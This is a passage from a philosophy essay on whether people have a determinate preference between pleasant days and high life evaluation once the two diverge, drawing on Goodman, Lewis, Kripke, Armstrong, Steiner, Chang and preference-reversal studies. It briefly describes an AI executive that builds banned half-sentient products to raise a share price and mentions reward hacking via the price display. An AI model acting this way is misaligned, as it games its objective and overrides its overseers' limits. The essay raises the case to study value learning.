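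A sceptic might object that this test works only because it makes the person imagine one feature without the other, so the means–end structure is really another disposition. I think the realist can accept that. The disposition is based on a belief the person already has, and that belief has a direction that the correlation lacks. E and L rise together in every life the person has met, but the person may believe that L produces E without believing that E produces L.

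Many people probably have no such structure, because they want pleasant days and a life they approve of, each for its own sake. The distinction between means and ends then doesn't determine how much weight each feature gets. Others may treat both features as signs of a third thing, "a good life", and their choice between C and D depends on what a good life involves. If their idea of a good life is no more specific than the examples they learned it from, the original question is still unanswered. Finding out that L started as a means doesn't settle the matter either. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* that people first want money for what it buys and often come to want it for itself. The same could happen with a high place on the ladder.

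### Grue, and which features a preference can be about

A sceptic about w may argue that the person's past choices fit E and L equally well, so there can't be a fact about which one the preference is for. An example the philosopher Nelson Goodman devised in the 1950s shows what is wrong with this argument. In the version in Sider's *Crash Course on Naturalness* (2024), an object is *grue* if it is green and first observed before the year 3000, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every green emerald anyone has seen is also grue. Past observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but nobody expects emeralds first observed in 3001 to be blue.

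We can do the same with preferences by defining a reward that equals a life's ordinary score until 2040 and ten minus that score afterwards. The choices of someone who has always preferred (8, 8) to (5, 5) fit this reward perfectly so far. If two rewards fitting past choices equally well meant that there was no fact about which one a person favours, there would be no fact about whether this person wants to be happy or miserable in 2041. There obviously is such a fact, so something other than past choices must help determine what people want.

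Dispositions help, because the person would presumably still choose (8, 8) in 2041. But they don't exclude every odd interpretation. Suppose we say that the person wants to live well until 2040 and badly afterwards, and believes that from 2040 onwards the high-scoring lives will be the bad ones. The strange belief cancels out the strange desire, so this interpretation also predicts that the person will choose (8, 8) at every date. Lewis warns in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that a wrong account of someone's desires can fit their behaviour if a wrong account of their beliefs makes up for it.

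His solution began as a reply to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam had argued that if a correct interpretation of our words only has to make our theory of the world true, then almost any consistent theory will be true on some correct interpretation. Sider explains how to construct such an interpretation. We take a mathematical model in which every sentence of the theory is true, and pair each item in the model with one physical object. We then let each word apply to the physical objects whose partners it applied to in the model. Every sentence of the theory is now true of the physical objects, whatever they are like. Lewis thought Putnam's conclusion was absurd, and inferred that a correct interpretation must meet a further condition.

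Lewis's condition is that some properties are more *eligible* than others to be what a word or thought is about, because they are more *natural*, meaning that they reflect real similarities between things instead of an arbitrary grouping. Green is more natural than grue, so an interpretation on which "green" means green is better, other things being equal. Lewis insisted that we don't create this condition by deciding on it, because the decision would need interpreting too. He wrote that "it takes two to make a reference", and that what a word refers to depends partly on what the thing referred to is like. He applied the same condition to beliefs and desires, which rules out preferences that reverse in 2040.

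It doesn't obviously help with C and D. Positive emotion and life evaluation are both ordinary features that people talk about, and neither has an arbitrary date in its definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, one of Lewis's measures of naturalness is how short and simple a property's definition would be in terms of the most basic properties. Nobody can write out such a definition of E or L, and it is hard to see why one would be much shorter than the other. When two interpretations tie for best on fit and eligibility together, Lewis's theory implies that the meaning is indeterminate between them. If E and L are equally natural and nothing else favours either, this part of the realist's case supports the opposing view.

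A realist could try to break the tie with a theory about the mind. Some philosophers who think consciousness isn't physical hold that conscious feelings are among the most basic properties. That might make E more natural than L, since E is closer to feeling. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions judgement as something such philosophers might count as basic, and a place on the ladder is a judgement about one's life. It would also be odd if a person with no leaning turned out to want pleasant days because of a metaphysical fact that has no connection with that person.

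Naturalness might give a stronger reason to exclude mixtures. A reward that depends on E alone is simpler than one that gives E a weight of 0.6137, so perhaps the person's w is more likely to be 0 or 1. Equal weights look simple too, but only on the scales we happened to choose. But Lewis allowed for "give and take" between naturalness and fit. If a person would reliably switch at 7.5 for C and at 5.5 for D, a weight of 0.7 describes them better than a weight of 1, however much simpler 1 is.

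The measure of naturalness is disputed. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, ask how far any single ranking of properties could fill all the roles Lewis gave it, and whether terms like "more natural than" are vague. Even if they are very vague, green may still be clearly more natural than grue, because the difference is so large. If the difference between E and L were small, it would be much less clear which was more natural.

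### Facts with arbitrary origins

Suppose that E and L are equally natural, that the person never wanted one for the sake of the other, and that the training cases gave no reason to favour either. The realist can still reply that the person ended up favouring one. Swedes drove on the left until 1967 and have driven on the right since. Either side would have worked, but there has always been a fact about which side they drive on. Similarly, someone who learned what a good life is from a cheerful grandmother might give E a weight of 0.7, but would have given it 0.3 if she had been sterner. This accident of upbringing explains how they got the weight, and doesn't show that they have none.

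The program that ends with weights of 0.65 and 0.35, for example, scores C above D even though its weights come from a starting guess that nobody had a good reason to choose. If the lack of a reason for w to have one value rather than another showed that there is no w, it would also show that the program has no w, which is plainly false.

A person who discovered that their weight came from an accident might want to reconsider it. The realist would say that this changes a preference they already had, and that whether to respect an accidental preference is a separate question from whether it exists. But the reply only shows that an arbitrary weight is possible. A programmer has to enter starting values before the program can run, whereas a person can go through life choosing between (5, 5) and (8, 8) without their brain storing anything that works like a weight.

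## The view that there is no fact about which feature is preferred

A person might go through life without anything in their brain that works like a weight on E or L. Anyone who thinks so can't infer it merely from the fact that past choices don't reveal a weight, since Neptune had a position before anyone found it. They need a reason to think that there is nothing to find. For C = (9, 4) and D = (4, 9), the argument goes roughly like this:

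1. What a person prefers depends on how they learned what to want, what they are disposed to do, and how they understand their own wants.
2. The person's learning and self-understanding treat E and L alike.
3. The person has no disposition to choose one of C and D over the other, or has only an unstable one.
4. Nothing else could make it true that they prefer C, or that they prefer D.

If all four claims are true, there is no fact about which life the person prefers, and w is indeterminate.

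Someone can treat E and L alike without giving them equal weight, which would make w exactly 1/2. A weight of 1/2 makes C and D a tie, and any small improvement breaks a tie. If C became (9.1, 4), a person with that weight would have to prefer it to D, but someone with no definite weight might be as torn as before. Suppose the admissible readings run from w = 0.4 to w = 0.7. At 0.4, the improved C gets a reward of 6.04, still well below D's 7.

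The argument applies to one person at a time. It fails for someone who wants a high place on the ladder only because they think it brings pleasant days, since their understanding of their own wants already favours E. Whether it works for anyone else depends on how neutral a real person's history and dispositions can be.

### Words for bundles of features

Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, compares happiness with strength. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, so we can say that Mike Tyson is stronger than an 80-year-old woman without listing his muscles. If we compare him with another very strong man, we may only be able to say that his arms are stronger and his grip is weaker. Alexander thinks "happiness" works the same way. It covers good feelings, satisfaction with one's life, a sense of meaning and more, but it isn't an average of them. He calls it an "unprincipled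 conflation" that ignores their differences. An average would score C and D at 6.5 each, but a conflation doesn't determine how they compare.

He imagines a child learning the word. Her father says that a millionaire with a loving family must be very happy, and her mother says that a prisoner in chronic pain must be very sad. After enough such lessons she can use the word, though none of them settled whether it refers to E or to L. Yet Alexander concedes that if someone shows her a Finn with a high L and a Costa Rican with a high E, she will have an opinion about who is happier. He guesses that random variation in her starting point gave her a model that favours one feature. If so, she is like the program whose weights came from its initial guess. She prefers one feature even though the lessons didn't settle which, so the no-fact view is false of her.

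Alexander's description of his own moral views fits the no-fact view better. Several train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area share the track between Balboa Park and West Oakland before the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. Moral theories similarly agree about ordinary cases but diverge elsewhere. Alexander says his own principle is something like "follow all the lines". Where the theories diverge, following either one seems repugnant to him because it takes him so far from the other. A person with that principle has no hidden preference for one theory. But someone can dislike both options and still prefer one, as when choosing between two bad jobs.

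AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks that most descriptive labels name bundles of correlated features. The bundle for happiness includes smiling, contentment, saying that one is happy, and certain brain chemicals. It also includes conditions that usually go unstated, such as being a living creature with a continuing identity. Some cases in which these features separate are easy to judge. A person whose facial muscles are frozen can obviously be happy without smiling, and a program that prints "I am happy" forever probably isn't happy. The case of someone who can't form new memories is less clear.

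We can redraw a purely descriptive label wherever is convenient, but "happiness" also marks something people want more of. If an AI system had the job of increasing happiness, and its designers decided that people without new memories weren't truly happy, the system could freely sacrifice those people's good moods to other goals. Armstrong uses the term *reward splintering* for the point at which the features that jointly defined a reward stop occurring together and the reward no longer has one obvious extension. In one of his examples, a system earns reward when people click a button to say they were happy with a conversation, and the people who click also smile. While the two occur together, it causes no problem if nobody has decided which one the reward is for. The reward splinters when some people smile and leave without clicking, and bored people click at random.

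The bundle account explains why a word might not apply clearly to C or D, but that explanation doesn't extend to preferences. Someone might have no idea which of the two lives should be called happy and still know which one they would rather have.

### How neutral a history can be

A person's history can fail to be neutral between E and L even if every life they have met scored equally on both. The child's father might have pointed at the millionaire's grin, or at his house. Two children could meet exactly the same lives and learn to attend to different things about them. A history is neutral only if nothing about how the person encountered the two features made one count for more, and few real upbringings would strictly meet that condition.

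A defender of the no-fact view can reply that a slight imbalance needn't produce a definite weight. The father's remarks about the grin might make w = 0.1 an implausible reading of what the child came to want, but leave both 0.4 and 0.7 plausible. A larger imbalance could narrow the readings to between 0.55 and 0.7. Then C would get at least 6.75 and D at most 6.25, so there would be a fact about the choice between them even without an exact w.

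The philosopher Fred Dretske hoped that learning could give a mental state a definite meaning. Roughly, if training recruits a state because it indicates something, then indicating that thing becomes its function, and later false alarms count as errors. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period of learning and the period of use, and that there isn't one. His objection applies to someone who picks C the first time they meet such a life, because they might be applying a preference they have finished learning, or they might still be learning it. Even a sharp line wouldn't settle whether the preference is for E or L. If a state became useful by responding to lives in which both features were high, nothing in its training makes it about only one of them.

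### Dispositions that change with the question

Small differences in how someone asks a question can change what people say they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) collect several examples in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Other researchers found that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. In a study of what people consider rational, some participants reversed their judgement after hearing an argument for the other side.

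Something similar could happen with C and D. Suppose a person who first hears about how the days feel would swap C only for a life with equal scores above 7.5, which implies a weight of 0.7. If they first hear about how they would look back on the life, they would swap for equal scores above 6, which implies 0.4. If neither order is the right one, both weights are admissible. The midpoint, 0.55, would be arbitrary, because a different pair of questions would have a different midpoint.

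A realist can say that the wording distorts an underlying preference, just as dim light distorts the colour of a coat. That may be true, but the realist then has to say which wording does not distort the preference. This is easy for many choices, because a calm person who has heard about both features is in a better position than one who has heard about only one. It is harder when two calm and informed versions of the same person disagree.

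The experiments make it plausible that some people have no stable disposition towards C and D, but they don't show how common such people are. An irrelevant number can raise the price someone will pay for both wine and chocolate without changing which they prefer. None of the experiments tested features that had always occurred together.

### Plus, quus and mistakes

Even a perfectly stable disposition might not be enough. In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic tells them that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" they have always meant "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes the definition, which amounts to this:

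x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the person has done fits both functions. The sceptic's suggestion is absurd, but Kripke asks which fact makes it false. The person may cite anything about their behaviour or their mind, and the sceptic grants them a perfect memory. So the question is what made it true that they meant plus, not how they know what they meant. The person might say that they were following a further rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting the combined heap. The sceptic replies that the person meant something equally odd by "count".

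The lives with equal scores are like the small sums, and C and D are like 68 + 57. E and L are the harder case in one respect, because naturalness doesn't clearly favour either of them, whereas Lewis could dismiss quus, like grue, as a less natural thing to mean.

Kripke rejects the obvious answer to his sceptic, that the person meant plus because they were disposed to answer 125, on the grounds that people also have dispositions to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone called Smith, who always forgets to carry and therefore answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If she meant whatever function her answers follow, 28 would be correct, and she could never get a sum wrong. Kripke concludes that the relation between what someone means and what they go on to do is "normative, not descriptive". Smith's meaning plus is supposed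 to make it true that she *should* say 38, even though she is disposed to say 28.

A related problem is that our dispositions don't cover every case. Some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so nobody has a disposition to add them. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass can be disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though no glass could survive the trip. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would still be an ordinary glass when it got there, whereas a person could add those numbers only with something like a brain the size of the universe. The answers such a brain would give don't reflect our dispositions. C and D don't raise this problem, because people can imagine both lives. A life lasting a million years could raise it, if understanding that life would require changing the person a great deal.

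The objection about mistakes is easier to answer for preferences than for arithmetic. If someone means plus, 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 whatever they are inclined to say. But if someone would choose tea over coffee whenever they were calm and knew what was in the cups, it is hard to see what they could be getting wrong. A preference may need no standard of correctness beyond the disposition. If so, a stable disposition to choose C is enough for preferring C, and Kripke's argument doesn't undermine that claim.

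The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that desires do have one kind of standard. A person who wants one brand of cigar doesn't get what they want if someone hands them another. But this standard concerns whether the outcome satisfies the desire, and further dispositions, such as a tendency to hand back the wrong cigar, might settle that too.

The reply is less convincing when people treat their own choices as fallible. Someone might choose C and later say that they had given too much weight to the pleasant days, and that D was the life they really wanted. Before choosing, they might ask which life would be better for them, knowing that their first inclination could be wrong. They are then looking for a standard to judge their choice by, and it is unclear where they would find one if all they know about good lives comes from (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8).

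### Dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes

Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of posts on how AI systems might learn human values, claims that people have no single function that deserves the name "True Values". To infer a person's values, we have to decide which physical system counts as the person, what to do when they contradict themselves, and how to extend what they want to new situations. He thinks there is no privileged way to make these decisions and that different ways give very different results. For example, suppose a man says he wants to survive but takes the risk of driving to work. We could say that he badly wants to survive and has a poor feel for statistics, or that he has a good feel for statistics and survival is only one of the things he cares about.

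Armstrong and Mindermann turned this kind of ambiguity into a theorem. They call a complete specification of what someone does in every situation a *policy*, written π. A *planner*, p, is whatever turns a reward function R into a policy, including all the person's biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if

p(R) = π

The observer in this theorem already knows the whole policy π, including which of C and D the person would pick, so the problem isn't a lack of divergent cases. Every reward function R is still compatible with the behaviour, because we can define a planner that ignores R and produces π.

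Suppose a person would always make the same choices as someone with w = 0.7. Each row of the table explains all of these choices, including C over D and (8, 8) over (5, 5).

| Reward function | How the person gets from the reward to a choice |
|---|---|
| w = 0.7 | picks the option with the higher reward |
| w = 0.3 | overestimates the weight of E by 0.4, then picks the option that seems better |
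| the reward for w = 0.7 with a minus sign | picks the option with the lower reward |
| 0 for everything | follows a fixed list of choices |
| 1 for whatever the person picks, 0 for anything else | picks the option with the higher reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better, doesn't rule out these explanations, though most of them look silly. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can compute the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The fixed list and the reward for doing whatever the person does are both little more than the policy, so they are close to the simplest explanations possible. Putting a minus sign on the reward and reversing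 the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite.

These claims assume a programming language in which such steps are short. The paper also conjectures, with arguments but no proof, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is much more complex than the silly ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias.

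The theorem concerns what an observer can infer, and it doesn't show that nobody has a true w. Armstrong and Mindermann write of failing to distinguish the "true decomposition" from the others, which assumes there is one. Adam Shimi made the same objection to Steiner, whose list of decisions explains why good values would be hard to find but doesn't rule out their existence. Shimi also separated two things that "no True Values" could mean. The first is that no tidy model of goals and beliefs will predict a person perfectly, which is uncontroversial. The second, more interesting claim is that no such model even comes close, which would need a separate argument.

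The no-fact view follows from the theorem only if preferences depend on nothing except behaviour and simplicity. Together, the theorem and this assumption would also imply, absurdly, that there is no fact about whether anyone wants to be happy or miserable, since the negative reward fits as well as the positive one. So preferences must depend on something else, and one candidate is the mechanism that produces the choices. People don't store a list of every choice they will ever make, and examining the brain would presumably confirm this, much as an electrician can tell whether a street lamp uses a light sensor or a clock.

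Steiner answers that facts of this kind need interpreting too. Knowing that natural selection shaped a person helps us work out what they want only if we already have views about what evolved creatures want. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly say that people in everyday life often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable that observation alone can't supply.

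The shared assumptions rule out the person who seeks the worst outcome and always fails to get it, but they don't obviously rule out the second row of the table. Some people would say that anyone who picks C has overestimated how much pleasant days matter, and others would say that this person just cares about pleasant days. If neither the person's mechanism nor their own reflections show whether the extra 0.4 is a bias or part of what they want, then 0.3 and 0.7 may both be admissible. This indeterminacy is much smaller than the theorem's, and more plausible.

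### Looking for something further

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. It also accepts Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984, which have the same weight, size and metal because American mints struck them from the same stock. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa counts as a mistake. But if a Panamanian drinks company picks the machine for its ability to recognise quarter-balboas, accepting them is correct and accepting American quarters is the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine arrived in Panama by accident, Dennett thinks that accepting its first quarter-balboa is neither a success nor a failure.

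Many philosophers would agree about the machine but not about people, because they think a person's thoughts are about definite things regardless of anyone else's purposes. Dennett rejects this distinction between people and machines. He treats natural selection as playing the part of our designer, and holds that when two accounts of what a trait is for are equally well supported, there is no deeper fact about which is correct. If pleasant days and lives worth approving of had always gone together for our ancestors, appealing to what evolution made us want wouldn't distinguish E from L.

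The vending machine never has to choose between a quarter and a quarter-balboa, whereas a person can pick C and leave D. The machine responds to both coins in the same way, so we have no reason to say it prefers one. The vending machine example shows that a mechanism can work in a definite way without settling what its states are about, but it doesn't show that the person's choice is unsettled.

A second example of Dennett's, based on Hilary Putnam's work, is closer to the case of correlated features. Some villagers use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. When visitors show them acetylene, they call it glug too. Methane is a natural kind, but so is the wider class of gaseous hydrocarbons, which includes acetylene, so natural kinds don't settle whether the villagers have made a mistake. Putnam, as Dennett reads him, would say there is still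 a fact about what "glug" means. Dennett says there isn't, though the villagers will come to mean one thing or the other once someone teaches them chemistry.

A realist could reply that the villagers always meant to leave the matter to experts. A person might similarly want whichever life is actually better, without claiming to know which that is. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions, those facts could then determine what the person wants. Alexander accepts something like this, saying that diverging moral theories are a problem for people like himself, who think that morality depends on our conception of it, but not for someone who can simply do whatever is right. But this reply only works for people who want whichever life is better, whatever that turns out to be. For anyone else, discovering that C is better wouldn't show that they had preferred it.

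Other philosophers answer Kripke by saying that facts about what someone means are basic, and don't depend on any other facts. Kripke calls this answer "desperate", though he admits that it may be impossible to refute. It is attractive because people seem to know directly, and with great confidence, that they mean plus. Someone who considers C and D and can't tell which they want has no such confidence. It would be strange to believe in a basic preference that made no difference to what they chose, felt or thought.

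According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke proposes on Wittgenstein's behalf that we can say someone means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough. A community could apply the same test to "happy" where its members agree, as they do about the millionaire and the prisoner, but they don't agree about C and D. Even if they did, their agreement would settle how to use the word, and the person might still not care which life is called happy.

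If a person has no leaning, it seems reasonable to claim that nothing further could settle which feature they prefer. The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that many people have no leaning. Alexander's child has one, and so does anyone who would calmly choose C however they were asked.

### How far the indeterminacy spreads

Someone who accepts the argument can still say that the person has some definite preferences. C and D both score at least 4 whatever w is, so the person prefers either of them to (2, 2).

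This is the main reply to one commenter's objection to Steiner. An AI system is *aligned* with a person if it pursues what that person wants. The commenter argued that if there were no fact about what people want overall, there would be no fact about whether a system is aligned with them, and so no alignment problem to solve.

But that would follow only if the indeterminacy affected every comparison. In the example of the city with a budget for any mix of E and L that adds up to 13, a program that delivered (2, 2) would fail the residents on every reading of what they want. The officials' even split, (6.5, 6.5), scores 6.5 whatever w is, while C scores between 6 and 7.5 if the admissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.7. So if the program delivers C, there may be no fact about whether it served the residents better than the officials did. Plenty of other systems can still be plainly misaligned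 in a world with cases like this.

Shimi also discussed *Goodhart's law*, the observation that optimising hard for a measure tends to make it a worse guide to what it was meant to measure. Arguments that use the law to show that AI is dangerous usually assume that people have true values, then show that optimising a proxy for them still goes wrong. Shimi considered this assumption the best case, because without true values the problem would remain and would be worse, or at least different.

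How local the indeterminacy is depends on which readings are admissible. The result for (2, 2) assumed that every reading is a weighted average of E and L. If a reading instead subtracts the squared difference between the two scores from their average, C gets a reward of −18.5, far below (2, 2), even though C is higher on both features. Alexander suspects that moral theories diverge about this much. Turning all matter into nervous tissue that feels euphoria might be ideal on one theory and an abomination from a religious point of view. If readings like these were admissible for our chooser, there would be no fact even about whether they prefer C to a life that scores 2 on everything. For most people they probably aren't admissible, because an admissible reading also has to fit the person's disposition to choose between these two lives, and most people would readily take C over (2, 2) however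 the lives were described.

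## The view that the preference is formed when the features part

On this third view, the no-fact argument is right about the time before the features part, but a person can acquire a weight afterwards. There may be no fact today about whether someone prefers C = (9, 4) to D = (4, 9), but they might form a preference by thinking the two lives over or having to pick one. People who hold this view usually add that some ways of acquiring a weight are better than others.

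A realist may object that if a predictable process leads the person to C, they were disposed to choose C all along and so already preferred it. But a child who will like olives at thirty doesn't like them at six, even if someone could predict the change. The preference a person forms depends on the process as well as the person, and a different process might have led them to D.

### A word that could have gone either way

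The philosopher Mark Wilson argued in "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) that the meaning of a word can develop like this. Maher retells his story in *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness*. Some Druids emigrated long ago to a remote island, where they still speak an old form of English. One day a B-29 bomber appears in the sky, and they call it a great silver bird. They go on calling planes birds even after they have mastered modern biology, and use the word "aves" for the class that includes chickens. In another version, the Druids first find the bomber on the ground in the jungle, where its crew is using it as a shelter. They call it a great silver house and conclude that some houses fly.

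Until the bomber appears, the Druids are the same in both versions. Afterwards, "bird" covers planes in one version but not in the other, and each use is consistent with everything the Druids said before. Neither group seems to have made a mistake. Wilson infers that, before the bomber appeared, there was no fact about whether the word applied to it.

Wilson thinks real words behave the same way. An object that weighs two pounds on Earth has a mass of about 0.9 kilograms, and the Earth pulls on it with a certain force. On the Moon it would have the same mass, but the pull would be about a sixth as strong. Nobody in 1600 knew this, and he holds that "weighs two pounds" was then indeterminate between the mass and the force. He compares speakers to thermometers. An ordinary thermometer measures the temperature of the air in the shade, but in sunlight its reading also depends on heat radiating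 from nearby objects. We can say that it measures air temperature only because we leave out sunlight and similar conditions.

A realist could reply that one group of Druids changed the meaning of "bird" without noticing, but would then need something in the Druids' shared past to show which group it was. Perhaps the right use is the one the Druids would settle on after seeing planes both in the air and on the ground and learning all about them. But in Wilson's story, each group keeps its own use whatever it learns, so the Druids would never settle on one. Real speakers might converge more often than his Druids.

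Preferences could develop in a similar way. One person might first encounter a life like C in a cheerful uncle who thinks he wasted his chances, and another a life like D in a miserable composer who is proud of her work. They could then extend "a good life" in opposite directions. But it matters little to the Druids what they call a plane, whereas someone who chooses between C and D may have to live with the result, which seems a good reason not to go with the first comparison that comes to mind.

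### Reasons for extending a preference one way

Armstrong, who regards happiness as a bundle of correlated features, suggests asking why a value mattered. People care about smiles mainly because smiles show how someone feels. If smiles stop matching feelings, it makes sense to keep caring about the feelings. Someone comparing C and D could likewise ask why they cared about how a life rates on the ladder. But if they find that they only ever cared about it as a sign of pleasant days, a realist would say they have discovered a preference they already had. The third view is needed only when this question doesn't produce an answer.

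A person can then turn to their *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. Armstrong's examples include consistency, simplicity, respect for the individual and analogy with other values. Someone who thinks people should be the judges of their own lives has a reason to favour L, since L is a person's own verdict. Consistency gives someone who has always urged their gloomy, successful friends to enjoy themselves more a reason to favour E. The same person could easily have both reasons. Where meta-preferences conflict, or give different results under different framings of the problem, Armstrong would accept that several extensions are possible and act on a cautious mixture of them, without reducing them to one.

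Features that have separated can also be combined under a broader one. Armstrong imagines an AI system that works as both a social worker and a police officer. It has earned reward for making people happy and for enforcing the law, but it has never had to choose between them. If it notices that its programmers approve of both, it could infer that the reward was for doing what they approve of, and use that to resolve conflicts between the two. A person might similarly notice that pleasant days and a high place on the ladder are both things they want for their children, and ask which they would want more for a child who could have only one, though they may not have an answer to that question either.

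Stuart Armstrong doesn't expect these methods to lead everyone to the same conclusion. In one post, he imagines an AI chief executive, trained to raise a company's share price, that makes half-sentient teddy bears grown partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans the bears and the company closes. But the shareholders own the only ones, which turn out to be excellent companions and bring their owners status. Armstrong thinks he could end up for or against the AI's plan. People judge such a case by comparing it with pets, servants or the medical use of human tissue, and their verdict may depend heavily on which comparison occurs to them first. Yet he calls human values "under- (but not un-)defined", because people rarely extend them in disastrous ways. Hardly anyone would conclude, for example, that the AI should have hacked the display of the share price. Similarly, the order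 in which someone hears about C and D might affect which they favour, but is unlikely to make them favour (2, 2).

Steiner, who denies that people have a single set of true values, gives meta-preferences an even larger role. In *Goodhart*, a post that sums up his series, he proposes that an AI system should learn how people want it to model them. Most people would want it to treat some of their habits as addictions rather than as things they value. A person might also ask it to ignore what they choose when exhausted, which could rule out some weights for E and L. If several models are still acceptable, Steiner doesn't regard them as rival guesses about one hidden truth. The proposal is circular, because a system needs some model of a person before it can learn how that person wants it to model them, but Steiner thinks this is acceptable.

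Elsewhere in the series, he calls a preference "competent" if treating a person as having it helps to predict what they do in a wide range of situations. A preference that reverses when the person hears the same arguments in a different order is not very competent. We can use this definition to describe when a preference forms. Before thinking about C and D, a person might give either answer depending on the wording. If next month they give the same answer however the question is worded, and that answer also predicts their choices between other lives, they have acquired a preference they lacked before.

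### Committing to one of two lives

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) gives a different account of how people settle such choices. She describes a diner who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier than the other. Whipped cream definitely improves the pie, but the diner still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally tasty, the cream would have put the pie ahead, so they weren't equal. Nor is the diner likely to be overlooking which is tastier, since they are the authority on what tastes good to them at that moment. Chang concludes that the two desserts are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Roughly, this happens when two things have very different qualities but similar overall value, as when a brilliant, sloppy essay and a dull,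 careful one both deserve a B.

C and D might also be on a par, which is different from it being indeterminate which is better. If the admissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.7, then on every reading C is better, D is better, or they are exactly equal, and it is only unsettled which of these holds. Chang thinks that none of the three is true of options on a par. She denies that indeterminacy explains hard choices, because we could then settle them arbitrarily, and she thinks it would be irrational to choose between a career in law and one in philosophy by flipping a coin. A defender of indeterminacy could reply that we dislike coin flips here because so much is at stake, not because of how the two careers compare.

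Chang holds that someone whose options are on a par can create a new reason by committing to a feature of one of them. Committing to having pleasant days, as people commit to a cause or a marriage, can make C the life a person has most reason to choose. Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't require anyone else to recognise it, and the person can withdraw it at any time. The person's other reasons limit what a commitment can do, so committing to (2, 2) can't make it the best life.

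People can also *drift*, which means choosing an option without standing behind it, perhaps because it is the easiest or the one their parents would like. Chang writes that "law schools are populated with drifters," and she thinks drifting is rational too. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she believes that what people do in hard choices determines which values they have afterwards.

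Suppose one person commits to pleasant days and comes to give E a weight of 0.7, while another drifts into C. If each is later offered (8, 5) and (5, 8), the first will score them at 7.1 and 5.9 and choose (8, 5), while the second may be as torn as before. An observer who assumed that choices come from a weight would infer a high weight from either person's choice of C. That inference would be wrong for the person who drifted, because the choice neither came from a weight nor produced one.

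### Does an answer report a preference or create one?

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people's preferences between bets can depend on how an experimenter asks about them. They repeated the work in a Las Vegas casino, with gamblers who staked their own money, and published the results in 1973. One pair of bets was:

| | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
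| Bet A | 12 chips, with a chance of 11/12 | 24 chips, with a chance of 1/12 | gain of 9 chips |
| Bet B | 79 chips, with a chance of 2/12 | 5 chips, with a chance of 10/12 | gain of 9 chips |

The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 88% put a higher price on B when asked the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Even among those who had chosen A, 87% wanted more for B. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people attend to the chance of winning when they choose between bets, but start from the amount they could win when they name a price.

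A similar reversal could occur with C and D. A person might choose C over D, which implies a weight above 0.5, but be willing to swap C for (6, 6) and D only for (7, 7) or better. Both swaps imply a weight of 0.4, so no single weight fits all three answers.

In a 1990 review of this research, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared theories of preference to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as they are, the second calls them as he sees them, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The first two both believe a pitch is a ball or a strike before the call, though only the second allows for mistakes. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct their preferences when asked, which is closer to the third umpire's view.

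But inconsistent answers alone don't show that a preference has formed, because we would also expect them if the gamblers had no preference before or after. Evidence that answers create preferences would have to show that one answer carries over to the next. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec came closer to this in 2003. They played students an unpleasant noise, then asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The students then named the smallest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths. On average, those who had started with 50 cents asked for about 60 cents, and those who had started with 10 cents asked for about 40. Within each group, people asked for more when the noise was longer. An arbitrary number had influenced the first price, and the later prices were consistent with it. Still, the two groups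 may have disliked the noise equally and just been unsure how much to charge for listening to it.

None of these experiments involved features that people had always encountered together. A thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) comes closer. Someone who feels that they are having dinner with friends usually is. Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, which separates how a life feels from what the person does. This is not quite the distinction between E and L, since a person in the machine might also rate their life highly. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and inferred that they care about more than their experiences. When Dan Weijers tested a version of the scenario in a study published in 2014, 84% of participants refused.

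Refusing to plug in might only show that people want to keep the life they have. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by asking people to imagine that they were already plugged in. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to unplug. De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, and told each group something different about their real life.

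| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to unplug |
|---|---|
| nothing | 54% |
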